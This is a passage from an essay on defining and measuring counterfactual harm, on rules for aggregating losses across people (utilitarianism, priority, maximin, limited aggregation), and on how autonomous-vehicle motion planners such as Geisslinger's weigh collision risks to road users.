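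Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a grimmer version. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels who are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp. It bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them all anyway, but it would be very odd to conclude that the drone did not harm them.

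Their own definition has two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default utility, a reference level of well-being that the evaluator chooses to suit the situation. Taking the action instead of some alternative must also have caused that outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, the evaluator imagines a different action but may keep some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the evaluator removes the heart attack but still assumes that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

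Beckers and colleagues apply this to a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead of it on a motorway. Its occupant, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, but much less severely than if it had carried on. With utilities of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the stationary car, the simple comparison gives Bob a benefit of 0.5.

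Under the rival definition, the car harmed Bob. The default utility is 1, since he could expect to arrive uninjured. The car did not hit the stationary vehicle, and if the evaluator holds that fixed and removes the swerve, Bob is unhurt. For strict harm, Beckers and colleagues add a third condition, that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. The swerve fails this condition, so the manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and still argue that it was right to swerve.

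Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unharmed. If he is right, and if alerting him counts as an available option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition cannot settle this, but it shows that the disagreement is about which options were available and whether Bob could have swerved safely.

For the city, this approach gives a harm of two deaths in every row of the table. If a driverless taxi runs over and kills someone, the taxi caused that death, even if a human driver would have killed the same person on another day. This way of counting seems right for a court or a crash investigator.

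The default utility also covers failures to help. A diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than he would have been with one. Beckers and colleagues count this as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues can draw the same distinction by changing the default action. Their method works less well when a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero by definition. A city would have the same problem if it made its existing driverless fleet the baseline, because the fleet's measured harm would always be zero.

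Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition blames some harmless actions and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. It could not handle the continuous range of doses in the aripiprazole study. They also offer a more elaborate version of their own measure, which deals with pre-emption by following only selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that an evaluator could choose the paths to get the desired answer. This objection is fair, but an evaluator could do much the same by choosing the default utility. The formula has an advantage for deciding between two designs before anyone is hurt, because it gives an amount of harm to weigh against the benefit.

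### The dispute over the penalty

A designer who can measure harm still has to decide whether to penalise it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm. A doctor does interventionist harm by giving a patient a treatment when patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. Measuring interventionist harm requires only a comparison of averages, which a trial can provide.

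Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to how medicine works. Doctors accept two treatments as equally good when trials show equal results, even though each might kill some patients whom the other would have saved. Nobody accuses a doctor who prescribes either one of breaking the rule "first, do no harm". They also point out that "in general, more people will die" when policymakers optimise a counterfactual utility. Minimising deaths while also limiting a particular kind of death cannot produce fewer deaths than simply minimising them. The city that kept its human drivers is an example.

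Supporters of the penalty can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case in which this answer seems absurd. You have to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at yourself, using either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet, and the six-chamber gun is the status quo. Switching to the seven-chamber gun scores +0.5 if it saves your life and −1 if it kills you, the same two-to-one weighting as λ = 1.

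| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| You live | You live | 30/42 | 0 |
| You die | You die | 1/42 | 0 |
| You die | You live | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| You live | You die | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by treating the result of each spin as pure chance. They work out your probability of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching to the safer gun raises your chance of survival by 1/42, which gives a score of 1/84, so the rule now recommends switching.

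They do not reject the penalty entirely. Suppose an antidote for a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns. But here, switching to the new antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and someone might reasonably give their deaths extra weight.

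Road deaths can resemble either case. Suppose the city has a million residents with equal exposure to traffic. If the fleet cuts everyone's annual risk of dying from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000, it harms nobody on Gelman and Mikhaeil's method. Now suppose the fleet's only fault is that it sometimes fails to recognise wheelchairs, which 1,000 residents use. The fleet still kills two people a year, but a wheelchair user's risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500. A penalty on harm makes much more sense here, because the city can say in advance whose risk will rise.

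The roulette case is also relevant to an older debate between Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, and the statistician Philip Dawid. Dawid objects to the assumption that there is always a fixed fact about what would have happened. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise that extends Pearl's approach to a world where some outcomes depend on chance. Like Gelman and Mikhaeil, it treats the results of the two guns as independent.

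Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
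| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop lesser drug resistance (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a switch would help at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

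This is a serious problem for anyone who counts the people harmed but ignores how badly they are harmed. Such a count treats saving a patient from death the same as sparing one some nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids the cycle because it uses the size of each gain and loss. When λ is zero or more, a switch away from the current treatment requires the benefit to exceed the harm. By their theorem, every such switch raises expected utility, so a series of switches cannot lead back to the first treatment. If the ranks from 1 to 6 are also the utilities, all three options average 3.5, and a doctor with any positive λ would stay with the current one.

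Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking. But that ranking depends heavily on the utility values. They show that one reasonable-looking set of values ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses that order.

The fullest defence of counterfactual utilities is Koch, Imai and Strzalecki's *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). They start from the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, among other things, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They prove that a person who penalises harm can satisfy all four axioms if the things being ranked include what would have happened under the other options as well as what did happen. The roulette player and the tuberculosis doctor therefore appear inconsistent only if we look at actual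 outcomes alone.

Koch and colleagues also apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. With bail, 6/7 of defendants avoid another arrest before trial, compared with 5/6 of those released. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants but causes one for another 12%. A judge who is especially concerned about harm from state coercion might reasonably choose release, even though it leads to more arrests overall.

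They object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution can be carried out in more than one way. Two formulas can agree when a person is certain to live or certain to die, but disagree for the probabilities in between. Under one, the safer gun is the better choice, while the other gives −1/21 again. The first formula also ranks the guns by survival rate, so the extra weight on harm doesn't affect the choice.

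The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but a coherent preference can still be a bad one. Keeping the six-chamber gun is a mistake even if it violates no axiom. Koch and colleagues accept that the decision-maker chooses the utility, and their result does not affect Sarvet and Stensrud's point about extra deaths. Consistency can also mean that when a city ranks several fleets together by a counterfactual utility, adding a third bidder reverses its preference between the first two.

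### What outcome data can show

A designer who decides to penalise harm still needs to measure it, which is hard because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a treatment. A randomised trial shows how many people survive in each group, but not which survivors would have died if they had been in the other group.

The survival rates do set limits. If p₀ is the survival rate under the default and p₁ is the rate under the new action, then:

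max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower limit applies because, if the action lowers survival by three percentage points, it must have killed at least 3% of all the people affected. The upper limit applies because the action cannot kill more people than would have lived without it, or more than die under it.

For both treatments in the original example, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The true values are 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for the other, but even a trial with a million patients could not reveal this difference. Detecting it requires knowledge of how the treatments work, such as evidence that treatment 1 is never toxic. Likewise, the fleet's harm could be anywhere from zero to two deaths, however accurately the city counts deaths.

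A similar limit applies to what an AI system predicts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a system whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions. An observer who sees only those decisions and their results can place bounds on how much counterfactual harm the model predicts, but cannot work out the exact amount.

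Records from ordinary practice can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients in a trial survive whether or not they get a drug. The trial alone is consistent with the drug harming no one. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug and half refuse it, and 70% of each group survive. If the trial drew on the same population, its 60% survival rate on the drug must be the average of 70% for choosers and 50% for refusers. Taking the drug would therefore lower the refusers' survival rate from 70% to 50%, so it would kill at least a fifth of them, or a tenth of all patients.

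Both sides of the dispute can use this finding. Sarvet and Stensrud show that such records raise the lower limit on harm in exactly the cases where they also help a doctor who only wants the best average result. Here, both sides would give the drug to patients who want it and withhold it from those who don't.

Without such help, an evaluator has to decide how to act on a range. They can assume the worst case, or they can minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the chosen action and the best one. Sarvet and Stensrud note that these methods can recommend different treatments even with unlimited data.

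Koch and Imai had earlier proved that data can determine the average value of a counterfactual utility in every population only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each option. The harm penalty isn't such a sum, because it depends on the combination of dying under one option and living under the other. With only two options, any utility that is such a sum ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility, which depends only on the option chosen and its outcome.

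A city choosing between human drivers and a single fleet can therefore count every death the fleet causes as, say, three times as bad as a death a human driver causes, and use crash data to choose. The fleet's two deaths would then count as six against the human drivers' ten. But the city cannot use the data to reserve the extra weight for victims who would otherwise have lived. Tripling every fleet death gives the same answer as setting λ at 2 and assuming the worst case, in which human drivers would have killed neither of the fleet's two victims.

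## Combining gains and losses across people

The city's choice between human drivers and a fleet was fairly simple to state because every loss was a death. Most decisions about machines mix large losses with small ones, and affect some people who were already much worse off than others. The aggregation rule determines how to combine these losses across people. Philosophers have mainly defended three rules, and an engineer can write any of them into a vehicle's software as a quantity to minimise.

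In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) compares outcomes using an example from Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one disabled child can move to the city, where the disabled child would get better treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives figures for how well off each child would be, and the last three columns show the results of applying the three rules to those figures.

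| Move | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | 9 |

Adding up the children's well-being favours the suburb, while considering only the worse-off child favours the city. Giving the worse-off child extra weight can favour either, depending on how much. Adding the square roots of each child's well-being gives a little extra weight and still favours the suburb. Adding −1 divided by each child's well-being gives more weight and favours the city. The city's total is then −0.150, slightly higher than the suburb's −0.151.

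### Adding up

Utilitarians value an outcome by its total well-being:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on. Bentham told his readers to add these values, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify adding them. The economist John Harsanyi offered a theorem as an argument for it in 1955.

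The theorem has three premises. First, each person's good follows expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble to them is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. Second, the overall good follows the same theory. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call the third premise ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the result.

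Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, the toss decides which of them gets their fruit while the other goes without. Each has a 50% chance either way, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. By the third premise, they are equally good overall:

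½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only)

If we set the value of "neither" at zero, V(both) equals V(Ann only) plus V(Bob only). When Bob is unaffected, the overall ranking must also match Ann's own, so V(Ann only) is Ann's utility on a suitable scale. The same reasoning works for any number of people. If we also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility is on the same scale.

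Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism. The theorem adds up utilities, which describe how good gambles are for a person and need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one at 10 and one at 0 have a total of 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi must also assume that people are neutral about risk to their own well-being, so that a coin toss between doubling it and reducing it to zero is as good for them as keeping what they have, which is hard to believe of someone whose life is going well.

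Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory offered one, which would make Sen's objection mostly a dispute about words. But a city that already measures well-being by, say, life satisfaction from 0 to 10 still has to decide whether raising someone from 2 to 4 matters more than raising someone else from 7 to 9. The theorem doesn't settle this, but it does show that, given its premises, the city's attitude to inequality has to match the right attitude to risk for each resident.

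### Extra weight for the worse off

According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it:

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f always rises, but more and more slowly. If f is the square root, raising a housebound resident's score from 4 to 6 adds 0.45, while raising a commuter's from 16 to 18 adds 0.24. A city using this rule might buy taxis with wheelchair ramps even if faster taxis would raise the simple sum of scores more.

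Parfit distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from caring about equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake has some reason to welcome a loss to the commuter even if it helps nobody, because it narrows the gap. Supporters of priority have no such reason, since they care about how badly off people are, regardless of how well others are doing.

The main difficulty concerns risk. Suppose every resident can have either a well-being of 4 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 10. If a gamble is worth its average to the person taking it, this one is worth 5 and is better for everyone. But the square roots give 2 for the certain outcome and an average of 1.58 for the gamble, so the city would refuse it on everyone's behalf. A supporter of priority therefore has to say that people ought to be more cautious about their own lives, or that what is better for each person can be worse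 overall. McCarthy's *The Priority View* defines the view mainly in terms of risk and concludes that it fails.

The city could instead apply the square root to each person's average prospects. The gamble would then score 2.24 and rank first, but the city would no longer give extra weight to residents who end up at zero.

### The worst off first

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the worst off complete priority. The rule is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum:

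V = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

One rule ranks options by how well the worst-off person fares. If two options tie, a common version compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Rawls asked what rules people would agree on for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or position in it. He thought they would judge each set of institutions by how the worst-off members fared.

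Harsanyi had used the same device almost two decades earlier, but his chooser had an equal chance of being anyone and maximised expected utility, which leads back to adding up gains and losses across people. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of Rawls's book, Harsanyi applies maximin to an ordinary decision. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight is.

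A year before that review, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called maximin as a rule of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. That distinction answers Harsanyi's plane example, but not his other cases. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to cure one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the drug goes to the cancer patient. Rawls designed his principle for the institutions of a whole society, so the doctor's choice may be an unfair test. But in another of Harsanyi's cases, maximin requires a society to deny higher education to some of its most brilliant members to pay for a treatment that very slightly helps its worst-off member.

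Rawls accepted results of this kind. He thought that passing over the worst off because others would gain more treated them merely as a means, which Kant had forbidden. Harsanyi answers that using someone as a means involves using their body, their abilities or perhaps their property, and refusing them a scarce drug uses none of these. If it did count as using them, refusing the healthy patient a cure for the sake of a smaller benefit to someone else would be a worse case of the same wrong. Harsanyi's argument is stronger, but it counts only against giving the worst off complete priority, not a milder one.

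### Small losses to many people

Adding up gains and losses is most disputed when many people each lose a little. Suppose a city could prevent one death by making its taxis drive more slowly, which would add one minute to each trip. Over a million trips, the delay comes to about 1.9 years. A person with 40 years left to live loses about 21 million minutes by dying. If a minute of delay counts the same as a minute of life, slower driving is worthwhile when it delays a million trips, but not when it delays more than about 21 million.

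| Trips delayed to prevent one death | Total delay | Delay measured in 40-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 0.05 |
| 21 million | 40 years | 1 |
| 100 million | 190 years | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1,901 years | 48 |

Beyond 21 million trips, the delays add up to a greater loss than the death, so summing losses favours letting the person die. A minute's delay in a taxi is much less bad than losing a minute of life, since the passenger can still read or look out of the window. But counting it as a hundredth as bad only moves the threshold to 2.1 billion trips. Maximin has no threshold because it gives priority to the worst-off person, who is the one who dies, however many passengers are late.

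Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejects adding up losses across people. Although a million one-minute delays sum to 1.9 years, nobody is delayed that long, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. No passenger could decently ask a stranger to die to save them a minute, and Taurek sees no reason why a million passengers could ask it together. If a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same for one person against fifty.

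He argues in part that a bystander may do whatever the person affected may do. You may save your own arm rather than a stranger's life, so a bystander may save your arm too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether the bystander might have a duty that you lack. This seems likely, because the bystander could save the stranger without losing an arm, as you would, or anything else.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues against adding up gains and losses across people for a different reason. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. Bertram (2006) quotes his most famous case in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup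 match for fifteen minutes, and his injury will get no worse if the rescuers wait until the match ends. Scanlon would rescue Jones at once, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

Comparing complaints one at a time gives much stranger results when the smaller losses are still serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's in which a person called Blue and a million others will die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70 or let all of them live to 35. Blue has the strongest individual complaint, but it would be very hard to justify denying a million people five years each for Blue's sake.

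Defenders of limited aggregation want to add up the years in this case but not the minutes of football. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues that saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one life, but that preventing very minor harms never can. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, his rule treats a person's claim to help as stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should then add up the strength of the claims that count on each side and satisfy those with the larger total. Under this rule, a one-minute delay does not count against a death, so the taxis should slow down however many trips are affected.

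This fits most people's intuitions well, but combining decisions can produce odd results. Suppose one death is as bad as 20 lost legs, and a broken arm counts against a lost leg but not against a death. A city faces two separate choices:

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Save 5 legs | Prevent a million broken arms | B |
| Second | Save 1 life | Save 21 legs | B |
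| Both together | Save 1 life and 5 legs | Save 21 legs and prevent a million broken arms | A |

Option B wins each choice when the city makes them separately. When it has to choose both As or both Bs, the arms no longer count because they are weighed against a death, so A wins by the equivalent of 25 legs to 21. Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation always leads to this sort of reversal or to another that is just as bad. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, denies that the problem is fatal. The reversal is still awkward for a transport department, because merging two budgets could change which option wins.

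Anyone who refuses to accept deaths to save other people time also has to explain how speed limits should be set. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, points out that a national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and that the main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet most people don't think the country is obliged to have one. Those who do would need to explain why a limit of 40 or 30 wouldn't be even better.

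American states have made this trade, and economists can measure the result. In 1987, the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimate that the higher limit raised actual speeds by only about 2 miles per hour and death rates by about 35%. In the 21 states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for every life lost. That is 7.5 million minutes, far fewer than the 21 million that a person with 40 years left would lose. If the typical victim had that long to live, these states made a bad trade even by the crude method of adding up minutes, though their legislators may not have known how many people would die.

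Norcross also argues from a pair of comparisons, without relying on what governments do. He holds that one death is less bad than a million broken legs, and that a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. It follows that one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that "less bad than" carries over from one to the next. Defenders of limited aggregation would probably deny that it carries over, since on their view whether a harm counts depends on the harms it is weighed against.

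### Fair chances and fair results

The best reply to the speed-limit example is that road users mostly trade their own safety for their own time. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-21-million chance of death shortens life by an average of one minute. A passenger could reasonably accept that risk to arrive a minute earlier, without anyone else giving up anything.

But this reply only considers everyone's chances before the trips begin. After 21 million trips, on average, one person will have died and nearly 21 million will have arrived a minute earlier. The person who died has as strong a complaint as if the city had chosen them by name.

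Suppose a company has to test a new self-driving taxi in a city of a million people. It can run the tests in a single district or rotate them through the whole city. Rotating is slightly more dangerous because the cars have less data on each street.

| Testing plan | People exposed | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One district | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Whole city | 1,000,000 | 1.2 in a million | 1.2 |

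Adding up gains and losses across people favours the single district. Someone who compares individual chances would choose the whole city, because nobody faces more than a tiny risk under that plan. Someone who compares individual results would find that the worst loss under either plan is a death, and might break the tie by counting deaths.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, takes it as common sense that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. Anyone who judges purely by each individual's chances has to disagree, because a one-in-a-million risk is far smaller than certain death. Norcross's earlier essay explains why he thinks chances cannot matter so much. He imagines one law that orders the execution of two people, to be picked at random from the electoral roll the day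 after it passes, and another that orders the execution of Fred and Barney, whom officials picked at random a few minutes before. The first law gives everyone on the roll an equal chance when the legislators vote, but it is no better than the second.

That example shows that an equal risk cannot excuse a pointless death, but chances may still matter when something worthwhile can't be achieved without a death. If Ann and Bob both need a treatment and there is only enough for one, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond used this sort of case against Harsanyi in 1967. Under expected utility theory, a toss between two equally good results is no better than either of them, so Harsanyi's sum adds nothing for the fairness of the toss. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a compromise in which numbers count, but a fair toss can matter more when the groups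 are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

People who value equal outcomes have a different objection to Harsanyi's proof. A coin flip could decide whether Ann and Bob both get their fruit or neither does, or it could decide which one of them gets it. Each person's chance of getting fruit is the same in both gambles, so the ex ante Pareto premise treats the gambles as equally good. People who value equal outcomes would prefer the first gamble, because it always leaves Ann and Bob equal while the second always leaves one of them with nothing, so they have to reject that premise.

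In the testing plans, the extra 0.2 of an expected death matters, but spreading the risk also seems to have some value. Rotating the cars would clearly be fairer if they were equally safe everywhere, but it would be hard to defend to the families of the extra victims if it tripled the expected deaths.

### Risk to people who do not benefit

An equal risk is easier to justify when everyone who bears it also benefits. A pedestrian who never takes a taxi bears the danger of crossing the road without getting a faster journey in return. Norcross argues that a bargain between drivers can't justify speed limits, because some victims are pedestrians and others die from the pollution of faster traffic without ever going near a car.

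Norcross concludes that most of us already accept deaths for other people's convenience, but the same facts could equally show that existing limits are unfair. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (*The Ethics of Risk*, 2013) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Nobody could drive or even light a fire if this right were absolute, so he allows exceptions. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, but not merely because the total benefit to other people is large.

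The pedestrian can benefit from such a system without riding in a taxi. She may have her shopping delivered by road, which puts other pedestrians at risk for her convenience, and the fleet may make her street safer by replacing careless drivers. But if the city counts every distant advantage, such as a stronger local economy, it will find almost any risk acceptable. In a sensible version, the city would look for benefits of roughly the same kind and size as the danger.

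Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* defends a related idea in American safety law, which often requires more precaution than a comparison of total costs and benefits would justify. Keating gives avoiding serious injuries priority over providing benefits because such injuries interfere with almost anything a person might want to do. He bases this priority on autonomy rather than well-being. On this view, a city could make taxis slow down near crossings even if the passengers' total lost time outweighed the injuries prevented.

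To apply Hansson's test, a city would need separate figures for people inside and outside the vehicles. Suppose a taxi fleet cuts passenger deaths from eight a year to four while pedestrian deaths rise from two to three. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but a pedestrian who never rides is in more danger. The city could reprogram the taxis to give pedestrians more room, and accept slower journeys or even a slightly smaller fall in total deaths.

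## How a vehicle's planner weighs risks before it acts

Before a taxi can give pedestrians more room, its software has to predict what would happen to them on each path the taxi could take. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot that did a very simple version of this. Every half-second, a simulator predicted where each of about 30 possible moves would lead over the next ten seconds, for the robot and anyone nearby. The software scored each result for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

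Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole that only the robot has detected. With just four possible moves, the scores might be:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They bump into each other |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

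If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the move that is safest for the person, so here it would turn right and bump into them.

In the tests, a second robot stood in for the person, and the robot being tested intercepted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued both 3 times, one 16 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explains that in the failed runs the robot had time to save one stand-in, but it set off towards one, turned back for the other and reached neither. Its software started afresh every half-second, and the two dangers were almost equal, so a tiny change could reverse its choice. Many of the rescues were also luck, because one stand-in happened to look endangered slightly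 sooner.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they considered the choice of rule a matter of ethics, not engineering. But almost any rule would have been better than none. Tossing a coin once and following the result, as Taurek proposed, would probably have saved somebody in every run.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that a consequentialist robot is more practical to build because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how a robot could follow duties or have virtues. A car's planner can use the same approach, but it also needs probabilities, because a cyclist may not keep going straight. It also needs a rule for combining the risks to different people.

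### From possible paths to risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that has both, and its code is public. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds detail and reports further tests of the planner.

The planner combines several positions across the road with several speeds to produce a set of smooth paths for the next two seconds, or about 28 metres of road at 50 km/h. It then works out the risk to each road user on each path, discards paths that are too dangerous, and takes the remaining path with the lowest penalty score. It repeats this process every tenth of a second.

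Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do:

R = p × H

To estimate p, a neural network takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and a map. For each moment ahead, it predicts the road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that spread falling within the space the car would occupy. The planner calculates the risk at each moment and keeps the highest value for each person.

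These probabilities cover uncertainty about where people will go, but not the chance that the sensors missed someone. They can also spread beyond the edge of the road into places no vehicle could reach, and Geisslinger points out that this makes the estimated probability of a collision too low.

### Estimating harm

A collision generally does more harm the more abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

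Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If two cars of equal mass collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, each changes speed by 50 km/h. If one at 50 km/h runs into the back of the other at 40 km/h, each changes speed by only 5 km/h.

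A second formula converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because every car has a driver but many have an empty passenger seat. The researchers set c_area equal for the two sides, because otherwise the planner would have treated the passenger's side as the better one to hit, even with a child sitting there.

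H is the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on a standard medical scale, which runs from minor injuries to fatal ones. Two collisions can so have the same H even if one is much more likely to kill someone. In the official British values, a death is almost nine times as bad as a serious injury, but Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. They also left out age and sex, in line with the legal limits on what a car may consider.

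### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner sorts its paths into four groups: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It chooses only from the best group that contains any paths. If any paths are valid, it picks the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise, it picks the path with the lowest risk.

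Geisslinger demonstrates the risk limit with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtook because following the scooter slowed it so much. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about overtaking. The planner had to look far enough ahead for this to work, because it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking when it looked only one second ahead.

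Putting a number on acceptable risk makes it easier to debate, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to choose the number. The planner also needs an aggregation rule to choose between two valid paths that endanger different people, since both are within the risk limit.

### Four costs

The planner combines four costs, three of which correspond closely to ideas from moral philosophy. For n road users, including the car's occupants, they are:

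- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between any two road users
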